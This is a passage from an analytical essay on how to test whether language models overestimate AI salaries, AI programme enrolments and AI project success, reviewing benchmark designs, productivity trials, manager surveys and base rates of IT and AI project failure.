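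Scoring the existing 22,044 estimates against the proposed wage would take almost no extra work, since no model would have to answer again. The proposed wage also has faults. It covers only jobs for which an employer sought a visa, and it may omit bonuses and shares, which a model might include in a "salary". But it can at least be higher for an AI job than for the job it is matched with.

A second problem would remain with either column. The team matched jobs on wage level but did not give the models that level. Suppose an occupation pays 120,000 at the second level and 140,000 at the third, and 60% of its AI jobs but only 30% of its other jobs are at the third level, with the rest at the second. A model given all this, but not the level of a particular job, should estimate 132,000 for an AI title and 126,000 for another. In a matched pair at the second level, its estimates would be 10%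 too high for the AI job and 5% too high for the other. At the third level, they would be about 6% and 10% too low. The model would seem slanted towards AI by 4 or 5 percentage points, even though its estimates were the best available.

The full files could show whether AI jobs tend to have higher levels. The January version is somewhat reassuring because it did not match jobs on level, and nearly every model still overestimated salaries more for AI jobs. Telling the models the level would remove the problem.

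### Graduates of AI programmes

The second comparison in the revised paper covers the number of degrees and other awards an academic programme confers in a year. The records come from the US National Center for Education Statistics. The sample has 608 programme-years from 2022 to 2024, each being one programme at one institution and award level in one year. Half are in the official category for artificial intelligence and half in 15 neighbouring fields such as computer science and information technology. The team matched the two halves on year, award level, the institution's size, region and type of control, and the programme's number of awards the year before. The team told the models the previous year's number and whether a record for that year existed.

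An ordinary percentage error is undefined when the recorded number is zero, as it was in 209 of the 608 cases. The team therefore added one to both counts and took the logarithm of their ratio:

log[(1 + estimate) / (1 + recorded count)].

On this measure, the ratio of estimate to record was 28.47% higher for AI programmes than for their matches, with a confidence interval from 12.80% to 46.32%. This figure is relative, so it could arise even if the models had underestimated every programme, provided they underestimated the AI ones less.

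Adding one to both the estimate and the official figure before dividing gives small programmes a lot of influence. An estimate of 3 graduates where there were none produces a ratio of 4, the same as an estimate of 399 where there were 99. Small errors about programmes too new to have graduates can therefore count as much as far larger errors about big programmes, and AI programmes are often new. Among the candidates for the sample, 73% of AI programme-years had a record for the previous year, compared with 93% of the others.

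Matching on whether such a record existed stops this difference from distorting the comparison directly. But when the team kept only the 462 programme-years that had one, the gap fell to 14.57%, with an interval from 0.28% to 30.89%. If the groups count in proportion to their size, the gap in the remaining 146 programme-years must have been around 85% to produce the overall 28%. New programmes thus explain a large part of the result. Perhaps the models predict that a new AI course will fill faster than a new networking course, which would be a slant. Or perhaps a new AI programme starts with first-year students, while a new networking programme is an old course under a new code, with students about to graduate. Counting how many of the 209 zeros belonged to AI programmes would help to decide between these explanations.

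Measuring errors on a log scale can also produce a gap between AI programmes and their matches when the estimates are unbiased. Suppose a new AI programme is equally likely to have 0 graduates or 10, while an established programme always has 5. Both average 5, so a model that answers 5 for each has the averages right. With 1 added to each count, its log error is zero for the established programme. For the new one it is log(6/1) half the time and log(6/11) the other half, which averages to an apparent overestimate of 81%. If AI programmes are harder to predict than their matches, some of the measured slant could come from this effect. Asking the models for a median instead of a single best guess, and scoring the two groups separately for accuracy, would show how much.

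Other checks support the team's reading. The gap was 32.56% when the team compared programmes within the same institution and 38.94% when it used only computer science for comparison, though both samples are small and both intervals are wide. The gap also varied by year: it was 17.65% in 2022, 7.69% in 2023 and 54.49% in 2024. The team could not distinguish the 2022 and 2023 gaps from zero.

Trabelsi and colleagues anticipate the objection that models rate AI highly because it is valuable. They answer that a matched comparison already allows for AI's value, since it counts only how much more the models overestimate AI cases than matched non-AI cases. This is arithmetically correct, provided the official record rises with AI's value. The graduate counts meet this condition, since a popular AI programme has more graduates and therefore a higher benchmark. The prevailing wage mostly does not,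 so the answer is circular for the salary comparison unless the benchmark was actually the proposed wage.

If a single pro-AI tendency lay behind both results, models that overrate AI salaries most should also tend to overrate AI programmes most.

| Model | Salaries, extra error for AI (points) | Graduates, relative overestimate for AI |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 18.9 | 26% |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 8.8 | 74% |
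| Grok 4.3 | 8.1 | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8.0 | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7.4 | 12% |
| Qwen3-235B | 5.9 | 10% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 5.8 | 22% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 5.6 | 7% |
| Granite-4.1-30B | 5.0 | 23% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.6 | 55% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.6 | 13% |

The correlation between the two columns is about 0.1. This is weak evidence against a common cause, because there are only 11 models and the second column has large uncertainty (five of its intervals include zero). Still, a model's score on one record poorly predicts its score on another. Excluding Claude and Mistral lowers the overall figure for graduates from 28% to 19%.

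### Reference points in a study of nations

Measuring bias about countries also requires choosing what to compare a model with. Choi, Choi and Jang (2026), in *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, distinguish bias as a gap between a model's answer and the world as it is from bias as a gap between the answer and the world as it ought to be. They use the first meaning for countries, arguing that states do behave differently. In advice about AI, a model that correctly reports higher pay for AI jobs would be unbiased in the first sense, even if the pay were higher only because of a passing fashion.

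The study runs five tests on four models, covering the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council. Each test has an explicit reference point, mostly taken from the council's records. In one test, which closely resembles the salary comparison, the models vote as a country's representative on 66 draft resolutions that failed, and the researchers compare these votes with the real ones. Predicting support where the country voted against scores +1, the opposite mistake scores −1, and mistakes involving abstentions score half a point in either direction. The United States' total was between 16 and 24.5 depending on the model, so every model overstated its support overall. China's total was −30 with GPT-4o mini but between 4 and 9 with the others.

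This is a better use of records than the comparison with the prevailing wage, because the models were asked to predict the recorded vote itself. But it doesn't subtract any general tendency to predict support from the error for the United States. In a further check, the models also predicted slightly too much support from ten elected members of the council. The published scores give an average overestimate of about 0.13 points per vote for those members, compared with 0.32 for the United States, so around two-fifths of the American figure may reflect a general tendency to predict support. The comparison is rough, since the elected members seldom voted against anything and their scores had less room to rise.

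A second test has the same fault as the salary benchmark based on the prevailing wage. It compares the models' answers with an accurate record of something other than what they were asked. Choi and colleagues took resolutions that had passed, told the models that one had failed because of a veto, and asked which permanent member had probably cast it. They count every answer as a bias against the country named, because nobody had vetoed any of the resolutions. But the models had to name a country, and the sensible guess is the one most likely to use a veto. A record of resolutions that no one vetoed can't show which country that is.

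Some of the questions, such as which of two countries is more "uncooperative", have no answer in any record. The researchers built what they call a pseudo baseline for these questions from countries' votes. A vote in favour earns 0.5, an abstention 0 and a vote against −1, and the formula adjusts for how often the country had proposed resolutions of that kind. By this formula, China ranks first on maintaining peace and security, the United States fourth and Russia fifth. All four models count as biased against China on six of the council's eight functions when compared with this baseline.

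Someone who considers abstaining uncooperative would score it differently and might get a different ranking. Writing the formula down lets people dispute that score, but it doesn't make the formula right. A ranking of careers that combined salaries, graduate numbers and vacancies would depend just as much on the weights.

### From an estimate to a decision

An inflated salary estimate matters most to someone who is choosing a career. Suppose a person earns 100,000 and could retrain, at a cost of 30,000, for an AI job that pays 105,000. If they keep the job for four years, they earn an extra 20,000, which is less than the retraining cost. If a model overestimates the AI salary by 11%, at 116,550, the extra earnings appear to be 66,200 and retraining seems worthwhile. The full 11% error affects this decision, not just the 7.5-point difference, because the person knows their present salary and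 doesn't need a model to estimate it. A measure that removes general optimism is right for deciding whether a model favours AI, but it can understate the harm to a particular user.

An error in a salary estimate, like an error in a project's estimated chance of success, matters most when the options are nearly equal. Trabelsi and colleagues asked for the salary estimates alone, in prompts that didn't involve anyone's career decision, so their results don't show that an inflated estimate changes what a model recommends.

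The same error can have the opposite effect on an employer. A model that overstates engineers' salaries makes building an AI system look more expensive to a firm than it is. The error would count as slant towards AI in the salary comparison, even though it could discourage the firm from adopting AI. It might equally lead the firm to buy a finished tool instead.

The graduate counts are even less closely related to advice. Overestimating them makes an AI programme seem larger or more popular than it is, which might attract some students and make others worry about competition for jobs. A clinic deciding whether to buy scheduling software needs to know what it will save, and neither set of records contains that information.

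## Checking advice against what AI projects returned

An analyst can use the results of past AI projects as a baseline for judging a model's advice. Suppose a clinic asks a model whether scheduling software will pay for itself, which the clinic will learn in a year or two. Before the purchase, the analyst asks the model for the project's chance of success and records the answer, the definition of success and the deadline. After the deadline, the analyst compares the model's estimates across many such projects with the share that succeeded. If the model gave each of 100 projects a 60% chance and 45 succeeded, its signed error is +15 percentage points. As in the salary comparison, the analyst then subtracts the model's error on similar projects that don't involve AI.

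### Scoring a stated probability

A forecaster is calibrated if things given a 60% chance happen 60% of the time, and likewise for every other figure. If 9 of 20 AI projects succeed, a model that gives each one a 45% chance is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help a firm choose between them.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, also rewards a forecaster for telling good prospects from bad ones. For each project, let *p* be the stated probability and let *o* be 1 if the project succeeded and 0 if it failed. The score is the average of

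(*p* − *o*)²

over all the projects. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. Here are four models' scores on the same 20 projects.

| Stated chance of success | Signed error (points) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 60% for every project | +15 | 0.2700 |
| 45% for every project | 0 | 0.2475 |
| 30% for every project | −15 | 0.2700 |
| 80% for ten (eight succeed), 10% for the rest (one succeeds) | 0 | 0.1250 |

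The last model is as well calibrated as the second but far more useful, and its Brier score is about half as large. But the first and third models tie, because squaring removes the sign of the error. The Brier score can't distinguish a model that overrates AI from one that underrates it, so an analyst looking for slant also needs the signed error.

The Brier score is attractive partly because a forecaster, such as a model, gets the best expected score by reporting its actual probability estimate rather than shading it towards 50% or the extremes.

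However, if firms follow the model's advice, the projects it rates at 20% never go ahead, and nobody learns whether 20% was too low. A record of completed projects can therefore be used to show that an adviser recommends too much, but it omits most of the projects that an overly cautious adviser was wrong to reject.

### Trials that randomize the use of AI

Researchers have measured the returns from using AI in several settings. A model's forecasts can be checked against those results, but the studies didn't test models' advice.

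The cleanest designs assign AI use at random. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from open-source projects (whose code is public), where they had worked for an average of five years. For nearly all the tasks, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI, and the developers recorded how long the work took. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

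The team also collected forecasts, so the trial is a small example of checking predictions against results. The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, while 34 outside experts in economics predicted a cut of 39% and 54 in machine learning predicted 38%. All three groups were too optimistic by more than 40 percentage points. The developers' forecasts did correlate with the time each task took, at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it, so they could tell which tasks would be long even though they misjudged AI's effect.

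METR offered most of the outside experts up to $50, minus an amount that grew with the square of their error. This applies the idea of the Brier score to a quantity instead of a yes-or-no event. The payment could not fall below zero, and the researchers acknowledge that this limit can let experts earn more by reporting something other than what they believe.

After finishing, the developers still thought AI had saved them 20% of their time. An analyst who asked them whether the tools were worth using would have recorded a success.

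The result doesn't mean that advice to use AI was bad for programmers in general. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and Becker and colleagues found evidence that the projects' size and the developers' familiarity with them contributed to the slowdown. In earlier trials that they review, developers finished set tasks 21% and 56% faster with AI. But those tasks were artificial, and one was to write a very basic web server, which AI had probably seen many times in training. If a model predicted that AI would save everyone time, its advice would look accurate or badly slanted depending on which trial was used to check it.

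METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, begun in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who returned from the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR regards both figures as unreliable because some developers who expected the most from AI refused to take part if they had to do half their work without it. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to refuse. METR thinks the real gain is probably larger than its estimates.

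### From more code to more profit

Saving time isn't the same as making money, and firms often track a measure between the two, such as output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling output per engineer within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before accepting. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

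AI may not have caused all of that. The researchers' preferred estimate is that developers produced 1.46 times as much with AI, based on comparing each developer's output with their own earlier output and with that of colleagues in the same month. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with developers who hadn't yet adopted, put the average gain at about 14% and 18%, and neither estimate was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use, because they attribute much of the company's rapid growth in early 2026 to the passage of time rather than to AI. That is plausible, but anyone who wants a single baseline figure still faces a wide range of estimates.

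The cost estimate is also incomplete. By April 2026 the company was spending $856 per developer per month on Claude Code, its main AI coding tool. If AI multiplied output by 1.46, about 14 of each developer's 44 monthly pull requests were extra, at about $61 each. That figure omits the time of the reviewers, who each handled about twice as many pull requests as before. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The study doesn't measure what a pull request is worth, so it can't show whether $61 is a good price. The company gave its staff unlimited use of the tools, and the researchers regard its results as an upper bound rather than an industry average.

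*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) traced the gains from writing code through to the use of new apps. The study used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and matched each new user of an AI tool with a similarly active user from the same week a year earlier. Developers who adopted everything from autocomplete to autonomous agents wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 180% more commits (saved batches of changes), worked on 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. In four app marketplaces, the study found more new apps but no increase in the total use of new apps during their first three months.

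Their explanation is that people still have to review, combine and launch what AI writes, so the slowest human step limits the whole process. A model's advice that a software firm should expect AI to nearly triple its output would be right if output meant commits, but far too optimistic if it meant releases.

Estimates can differ widely even for similar activity. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026), which covers 160,000 developers, puts the increase in quarterly code contributions at 3.6%. This may be lower than the 180% estimate partly because the 180% is for people who adopted every generation of tools, while the 3.6% reflects how much developers were using AI, which wrote an estimated 29% of new Python functions in the United States.

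### Whose payoff

People deciding whether to learn to use AI at work may care more about their pay than about their employer's output. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces to official records of earnings and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations highly exposed to chatbots, such as accounting, teaching and software development. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, workers who used chatbots had fared no differently from similar workers who didn't, and the estimates rule out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 2%. The same was true of people who used chatbots every day and of those who reported large productivity gains.

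Advice to adopt a chatbot in 2023 or 2024 would look too enthusiastic judged by workers' pay if it had promised them a raise, but it could still have been good for the employer. In workplaces that encouraged chatbots, paid for them and trained people to use them, 19% of workers reported saving more than an hour a day, and 85% of all users said they put the time saved into other tasks. If workers did more for the same pay, the firm gained. Humlum and Vestergaard couldn't check whether firms gained, because their data on firms' finances ended in 2022.

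A small group of chatbot users, those who switched occupations, did better than the average. They tended to move into better-paid occupations, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. Chatbots may not be the cause, since people who change occupation often do so for better pay.

Private gains can also differ from gains to society. If total use of new apps is flat, a developer who uses AI to launch a successful app may be taking users from other developers. The advice to launch it would be right for the developer but of little value to society. The reverse can happen when a firm pays for an experiment that fails and its competitors learn from it for free. The analyst therefore has to decide whom the model was supposed to be advising, because advice to a firm should be judged by that firm's returns, and advice to a government by the total returns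 to society.

### What managers report

Surveys of managers are the broadest evidence on payoffs, and they report success rates from 3% to 80%. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,719 people that the consultancy McKinsey ran in May and June 2026. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The other figures in the table come from press accounts. Business Today's *AI budgets are rising, but costs are becoming a bigger problem* covers a Wharton business school survey, while ITPro's *‘Organizations will not generate cost savings from AI at this point’* and NDTV's *Just 13% Of Companies Getting Real Return On Investment From AI* cover two surveys by the research firm Gartner.

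| What counts as success | Share reporting it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI improved the respondent's own productivity | 80% | Tinkoff and colleagues |
| AI added anything to the organisation's operating profit | 37% | Tinkoff and colleagues |
| Strongly positive returns on AI spending | 28% | Business Today |
| AI added significant value | 13% | NDTV |
| Any effect on the firm's employment or productivity in three years | about 10% | Yotzov and colleagues |
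| Significant value and at least 5% of operating profit | 6% | Tinkoff and colleagues |
| The desired cost savings | 3% | ITPro |

Suppose a model gave a typical firm a 40% chance of success with AI. Its signed error would be +3 points if success meant any contribution to profit, +27 if it meant significant value, and −40 if it meant that employees felt more productive. Some of this spread arises because the surveys asked different people. But three of the rows come from the same McKinsey survey, and their figures range from 6% to 80%.

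None of these rows measures how often individual projects succeed. A firm with several AI projects can report a contribution to profit if only one of them works. If each project had a 10% chance of contributing and the results were independent, a firm with five projects would have a 41% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9⁵). A project can also contribute to profit without recovering its cost over its lifetime. Conversely, a tool that saves a large company 50,000 a year may be an excellent purchase but too small for an executive to notice in the accounts.

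The 80% figure needs the most caution, given how wrong METR's developers were about their own speed. In a later survey about AI use at work, METR (2026) asked people how much AI had changed the value of what they produced. Respondents estimated 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026. METR has doubts about the size of these estimates, and its own staff gave the lowest of any group, possibly because they remembered the earlier trial.

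Managers' forecasts have also exceeded results. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce over the following year, but only 14% reported a year later that it had. The pattern was the same for the 552 people who answered both surveys, so a change in respondents doesn't explain it. The share expecting cuts in the coming year has since risen to 39%. According to Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026), management's optimism about AI has no measurable link to productivity. A language model trained on such forecasts could easily have picked up their optimism.

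### Who adopts, and when to look

Apart from METR's trials, all of these figures come from people and firms that chose whether to adopt AI. At the company that He and colleagues studied, early adopters already produced far more pull requests than their colleagues before they started using AI. The researchers therefore compared developers' output with their own past output. Surveys of managers lack this correction. In McKinsey's survey, nearly three-quarters of the organisations that profited most had fundamentally redesigned their workflows around AI, compared with a quarter of the others. The redesign may have produced the profits, or well-run firms may be better at both redesigning workflows and making a profit.

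Selection matters for judging advice because the firms a model advises often haven't adopted AI. Suppose 30 firms in 100 buy an AI tool unprompted because they have good data and suitable staff, and 60% of them succeed. Only 30% of the other 70 would succeed if they bought it. A model that gives all 100 firms a 60% chance of success would look perfectly calibrated against the existing adopters, but the true rate across all 100 is 39%. METR's second experiment had the opposite problem because the people likely to gain most stayed out.

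An analyst also has to decide when to measure a project's returns. Humlum and Vestergaard connect their findings to the productivity J-curve, described by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson. A firm that adopts a major new technology spends money and time on training and reorganisation before it sees the benefits, so its measured productivity first dips and then rises. Suppose a project costs 140 in its first year, including retraining, then returns 60 in the second year and 120 in the third. It is down 140 after one year and 80 after two, but up 40 after three. The same advice to buy would count as a failure at the first two dates and a success at the third.

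He and colleagues found no dip, but the size of the gain depended on when they measured it. Developers produced 1.51 times as many pull requests three months after adopting AI, 1.55 times after six months and 1.99 times after nine. In the Danish data, employers were spending on training and integration with no visible result in earnings, which fits the bottom of a J-curve and fits equally well with chatbots that never raise anyone's pay. A defender of any disappointing project can say that the upturn will come later, so the analyst should set the date for judging results before the project starts.

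Waiting longer creates another problem because the technology changes. The developers in METR's first trial mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and the Danish earnings records stop in December 2024. Firms can now buy much stronger systems. A prediction that AI would slow experienced developers down would have been right in early 2025 but might well have been wrong a year later. After a three-year wait, the analyst would be grading advice about tools that hardly anyone still buys, given by a model that its developer has probably replaced.

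Today's model may have been trained on the results of projects that ended years ago, so the shortcut of asking it about them may test recall instead of forecasting. Unpublished projects would be safer to use, if firms were willing to share their records.

### Good decisions that fail

Even a timely and accurate record is weak evidence about a single piece of advice. By the break-even rule, a project that will probably fail can still be worth trying, but people find this hard to accept. In 1988, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey published experiments on what they called outcome bias, in which they asked people to rate decisions such as a surgeon's choice to operate. Participants rated the decision more favourably when the patient lived than when the patient died, even though the surgeon had the same information in both cases.

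A project's outcome is still some evidence of whether the advice was slanted, and an analyst can calculate how much. Suppose the analyst thinks a model is equally likely to be sound, in which case 60% of the projects it recommends succeed, or slanted, in which case only 45% do. One project then fails. A failure has a 40% chance if the model is sound and a 55% chance if it is slanted, so the probability that it is slanted rises from 50% to 0.55/(0.55 + 0.40), or about 58%. A success would have lowered it to about 43%. A firm that has lost money on an AI tool will probably feel much surer than 58% that the advice was bad.

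### How many projects it takes

To reach a firmer conclusion, the analyst has to collect more results. Suppose again that the model says 60% every time and the true rate is 45%. The analyst wants an 80% chance of detecting the error and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, counting errors in either direction. The number of projects required is

*n* = [(1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40) + 0.84 × √(0.45 × 0.55)) / (0.60 − 0.45)]² ≈ 84.4,

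or 85 after rounding up. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance, while the square roots measure how much individual results vary. Because the gap between the two rates is squared in the denominator, smaller errors are much harder to find. If the true rate were 55%, the analyst would need about 760 projects.

Comparing the model's error on AI with its error on other technologies also takes more projects. If the model gives every project a 60% chance of success, but 45% of AI projects and 60% of the others succeed, detecting the difference with the same reliability takes about 170 projects of each kind.

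All of this assumes that the projects succeed or fail independently, and AI projects often don't. A rise in the price of AI services, a much better model or a recession would affect nearly all of them at once. If the results of any two projects have a correlation of ρ, then *n* projects carry as much information about the success rate as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, the 85 projects are worth only 9 independent ones, and 1,000 projects are worth 9.9. The effective sample never exceeds 10 however many projects the analyst adds, because more projects average away their individual luck but not the luck they share. With an effective sample of 10, the chance of detecting the error falls from 80% to roughly one in six. Even a correlation of 0.01 would raise the required number from 85 to about 560.

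Adding results from different years helps if each year's shock is independent of the others. With a correlation of 0.1 within each year and 85 projects a year, the analyst would need ten years of results. By then, the first tools in the sample would be long obsolete. Spreading the sample across industries and countries may reduce the correlation more quickly, but not the part caused by shocks from the AI companies.

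The problem is most severe for AI share prices. Suppose there is a 60% chance of a boom, in which 90% of AI companies' shares beat the market, and a 40% chance of a crash, in which only 10% do. Each share then has a 58% chance of beating the market (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1), so a model that gives 58% for each of 200 shares is correct every time. Yet if there is a boom, about 180 of the shares beat the market and the model seems too pessimistic by 32 points. If there is a crash, about 20 do and it seems too optimistic by 48. Any two shares' results have a correlation of about 0.63, so all 200 together provide less evidence than two independent cases would.

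An analyst who scored models' investment advice during a boom would be testing it against a single event, and enthusiasm for AI would look like good judgement whatever the reasons behind it. Comparing AI companies with one another removes most of the boom's shared effect and would show whether a model can tell the better companies from the worse, but not whether the client should have held AI shares at all.

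## Using the failure rates of past technology projects

Before buying a scheduling tool, a clinic can look at what happened to others that bought similar tools. Those purchases are the reference class, and the share that succeeded or failed is the base rate. If a model gives the clinic a 70% chance of success but only 30% of comparable purchases succeeded, the estimate looks too optimistic.

Planners call this reference class forecasting. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky laid its foundations in 1979, and Kahneman returned to it with Dan Lovallo in 2003. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) sets out the procedure for large projects. The forecaster first chooses a class of similar past projects, large enough for meaningful statistics but narrow enough for a fair comparison. The forecaster then finds the distribution of their results, such as the share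 that failed or the spread of their final costs, and places the new project within it, near the average unless there is a good reason to put it elsewhere.

Flyvbjerg retells Kahneman's story about a team writing a new school curriculum in Israel. The members guessed they would need 18 to 30 months. Someone asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. He recalled that about 40% had never finished, that the rest had taken seven to ten years, and that the present team was, if anything, slightly below average. The expert had based his first estimate on the project itself, which Kahneman calls the inside view, and his second on other projects, which Kahneman calls the outside view. The team carried on anyway and finished after eight years, but the curriculum was hardly used.

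A language model may be in the same position as the expert. It has probably learned about many failed software projects, but a prompt that describes one tool and one clinic encourages it to take the inside view. An analyst could ask for the base rate in a separate prompt to check whether the model can give a figure that its advice doesn't reflect.

### Adjusting for the case

Suppose 30% of comparable purchases succeeded, and this clinic has clean appointment records, which 60% of the successful buyers had but only 30% of the unsuccessful ones. Of 100 past buyers, 18 of the 30 that succeeded had clean records, and so did 21 of the 70 that failed. The success rate among buyers with clean records was therefore 18 out of 39, or 46%. The same calculation in odds is

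(0.30 / 0.70) × 2 = 0.857, and 0.857 / (1 + 0.857) = 0.46,

where 2 is how many times likelier the evidence is under success than under failure.

The analyst can also work backwards from a model's estimate. A 60% chance of success for this clinic is justified only if the clinic's details are 3.5 times as likely in a project that succeeds as in one that fails, so the analyst can check whether anything in the prompt supports that ratio.

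A second fact as strong as the clean records would raise the chance from 46% to 63%, but only if the two facts were independent among both successful and failed projects. Clinics with clean records probably tend to have capable technical staff too, so counting both facts in full would count some of the evidence twice. Something found in nearly every project, such as an enthusiastic manager or an impressive vendor demonstration, shouldn't change the estimate.

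This adjustment can bring the optimism back. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) recommends adjusting only on strong evidence that a project is better or worse than its predecessors. *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) similarly warns about adjustments that lack objective evidence, including those based on planners' views of their own capabilities. The warning also applies to language models, which can produce a plausible reason why almost any firm is better placed than average.

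### What happened to ordinary IT projects

*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 information technology (IT) projects that finished between 2002 and 2014. It divides actual cost by estimated cost for the 4,677 projects that had both figures. The median ratio was 1.0, so the typical project came in on budget. The mean was 1.8, because a few projects went far over. The worst overrun was on a small job to customise workflow software, which had a budget of $1,500 and cost $425,000.

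Above a ratio of 2, the data fit a power law, a curve on which extreme values are rare but much less rare than under the familiar bell curve. Among projects that cost more than twice their budget, the fitted share that cost more than *x* times the budget is

(*x* / 2)^−1.3,

which comes to about 12% for *x* = 10. The real share was somewhat higher, since the observed tail is fatter than the curve beyond that point. The paper gives the number of projects in the tail as 495 and their share as 26.5%, but 495 out of 4,677 is 10.6%. The larger percentage may be their share of the projects that went over budget.

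These figures are measurements, but the sample makes projects look more successful than they were. Only 29 of the 367 firms approached agreed to take part, and the data leave out projects that firms terminated. The data also record how well projects kept to a budget, which the researchers distinguish from whether the finished system met its users' needs. Whether a project doubled its budget or met it exactly doesn't establish whether the result was worth having.

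The CHAOS reports, from the research firm Standish Group, are the usual source for the claim that most software projects fail. *The rise and fall of the Chaos report figures*, a talk by Eveleens (2009), gives the 1994 results as 16% successful, 53% "challenged" and 31% failed. The failure rate is therefore 84% if challenged projects count as failures and 31% if they don't.

Eveleens and Verhoef (2010) applied Standish's definitions to their own data, 5,457 forecasts for 1,211 projects, and found that the resulting figures didn't reflect what had happened in those projects. They call the Standish figures meaningless because the figures average forecasts with unknown biases. They also argue that managing by these definitions corrupts estimation. If two identical projects each cost 100, the one budgeted at 130 counts as a success and the one budgeted at 80 does not. The same problem affects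 any ratio of actual to estimated cost, although Flyvbjerg and colleagues report that estimating practices were similar across their projects.

### Where the AI failure rates come from

In 2024 the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, published the most quoted sentence about AI projects. Asia Financial's *Study Suggests Ways to Overcome High Failure Rate in AI Projects* gives the full claim that "by some estimates" more than 80% of AI projects fail, twice the rate for IT projects that don't involve AI. RAND was repeating other people's estimates. For its own study, it interviewed 65 data scientists and engineers about why projects fail, which couldn't measure how often they do. Tom's Hardware's *Research shows more than 80% of AI projects fail* presented the figure as RAND's finding and changed the comparison from IT projects to startups.

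The 95% figure that spread in August 2025 comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), which says that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return" from generative AI. NANDA, an MIT Media Lab project that develops protocols for AI agents, produced the report. The figure appears to rest on a chart of task-specific tools, which organisations build or buy for a particular job. According to the chart, 60% of organisations had investigated such a tool, 20% had piloted one and 5% had implemented one successfully.

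The 95% therefore includes the 80% of organisations that never ran a pilot. Raynovich (2025), in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, compares this to calling 95% of drivers failures when 80% of them have no car. Of the organisations that ran a pilot, 5 in 20, or 25%, succeeded, as the podcast host Rob Wiblin also points out.

In the chart, a tool counted as successful only if users or executives had described its effect on productivity or profit as marked and sustained. An organisation with a modest gain counted as a failure, so the chart doesn't establish "zero return". Raynovich quotes Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, who made this objection and found no other support in the report for the 95% figure. The report's appendix defines success differently, as deployment beyond the pilot with measurable performance indicators. It also includes the caveat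 that six months may be too short a period to follow projects involving complex systems.

The sample is small. Challapally and colleagues interviewed people from 52 organisations, and they describe the chart as based on individual interviews, with sample sizes that vary by category. If the percentages refer to all 52, about ten organisations ran a pilot and about three of those succeeded. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%.

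The claim then changed in the press. Estrada (2025) described the successful 5% as pilots that achieve rapid revenue growth, a narrower test than the report's. Kahn (2025), in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, described the other 95% as pilots with no discernible savings or profits, which differs from both the report's claim and Estrada's. Kahn also notes that NANDA develops an alternative to current methods and so might gain from the impression that they fail, though he saw no sign that this had skewed the results.

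Most readers see two other figures only second-hand. Kahn reports that the consultancy Capgemini found in 2023 that 88% of AI pilots had failed to reach production, and that S&P Global found in 2025 that 42% of generative AI pilots were abandoned. Both could be right, because a pilot still running has neither reached production nor been abandoned. But the 42% may be a share of companies rather than pilots, in which case it isn't the chance that any one pilot will be abandoned.

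MSOE's *Why AI Projects Fail* cites Gartner's prediction that firms would abandon at least 30% of generative AI projects after the proof of concept by the end of 2025. That date has passed, but the figure is still a forecast, and finding the actual rate would require counting the projects.

All these figures are for tools from 2025 or earlier. The 2026 surveys of managers measure how many firms gained from AI, not how many projects failed, so they can't be used to update the older rates. Today's tools are better, and projects may well succeed more often. Still, Flyvbjerg and colleagues found no significant change in the size of IT overruns over 13 years, even though the technology improved greatly in that time.

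### Choosing a reference class

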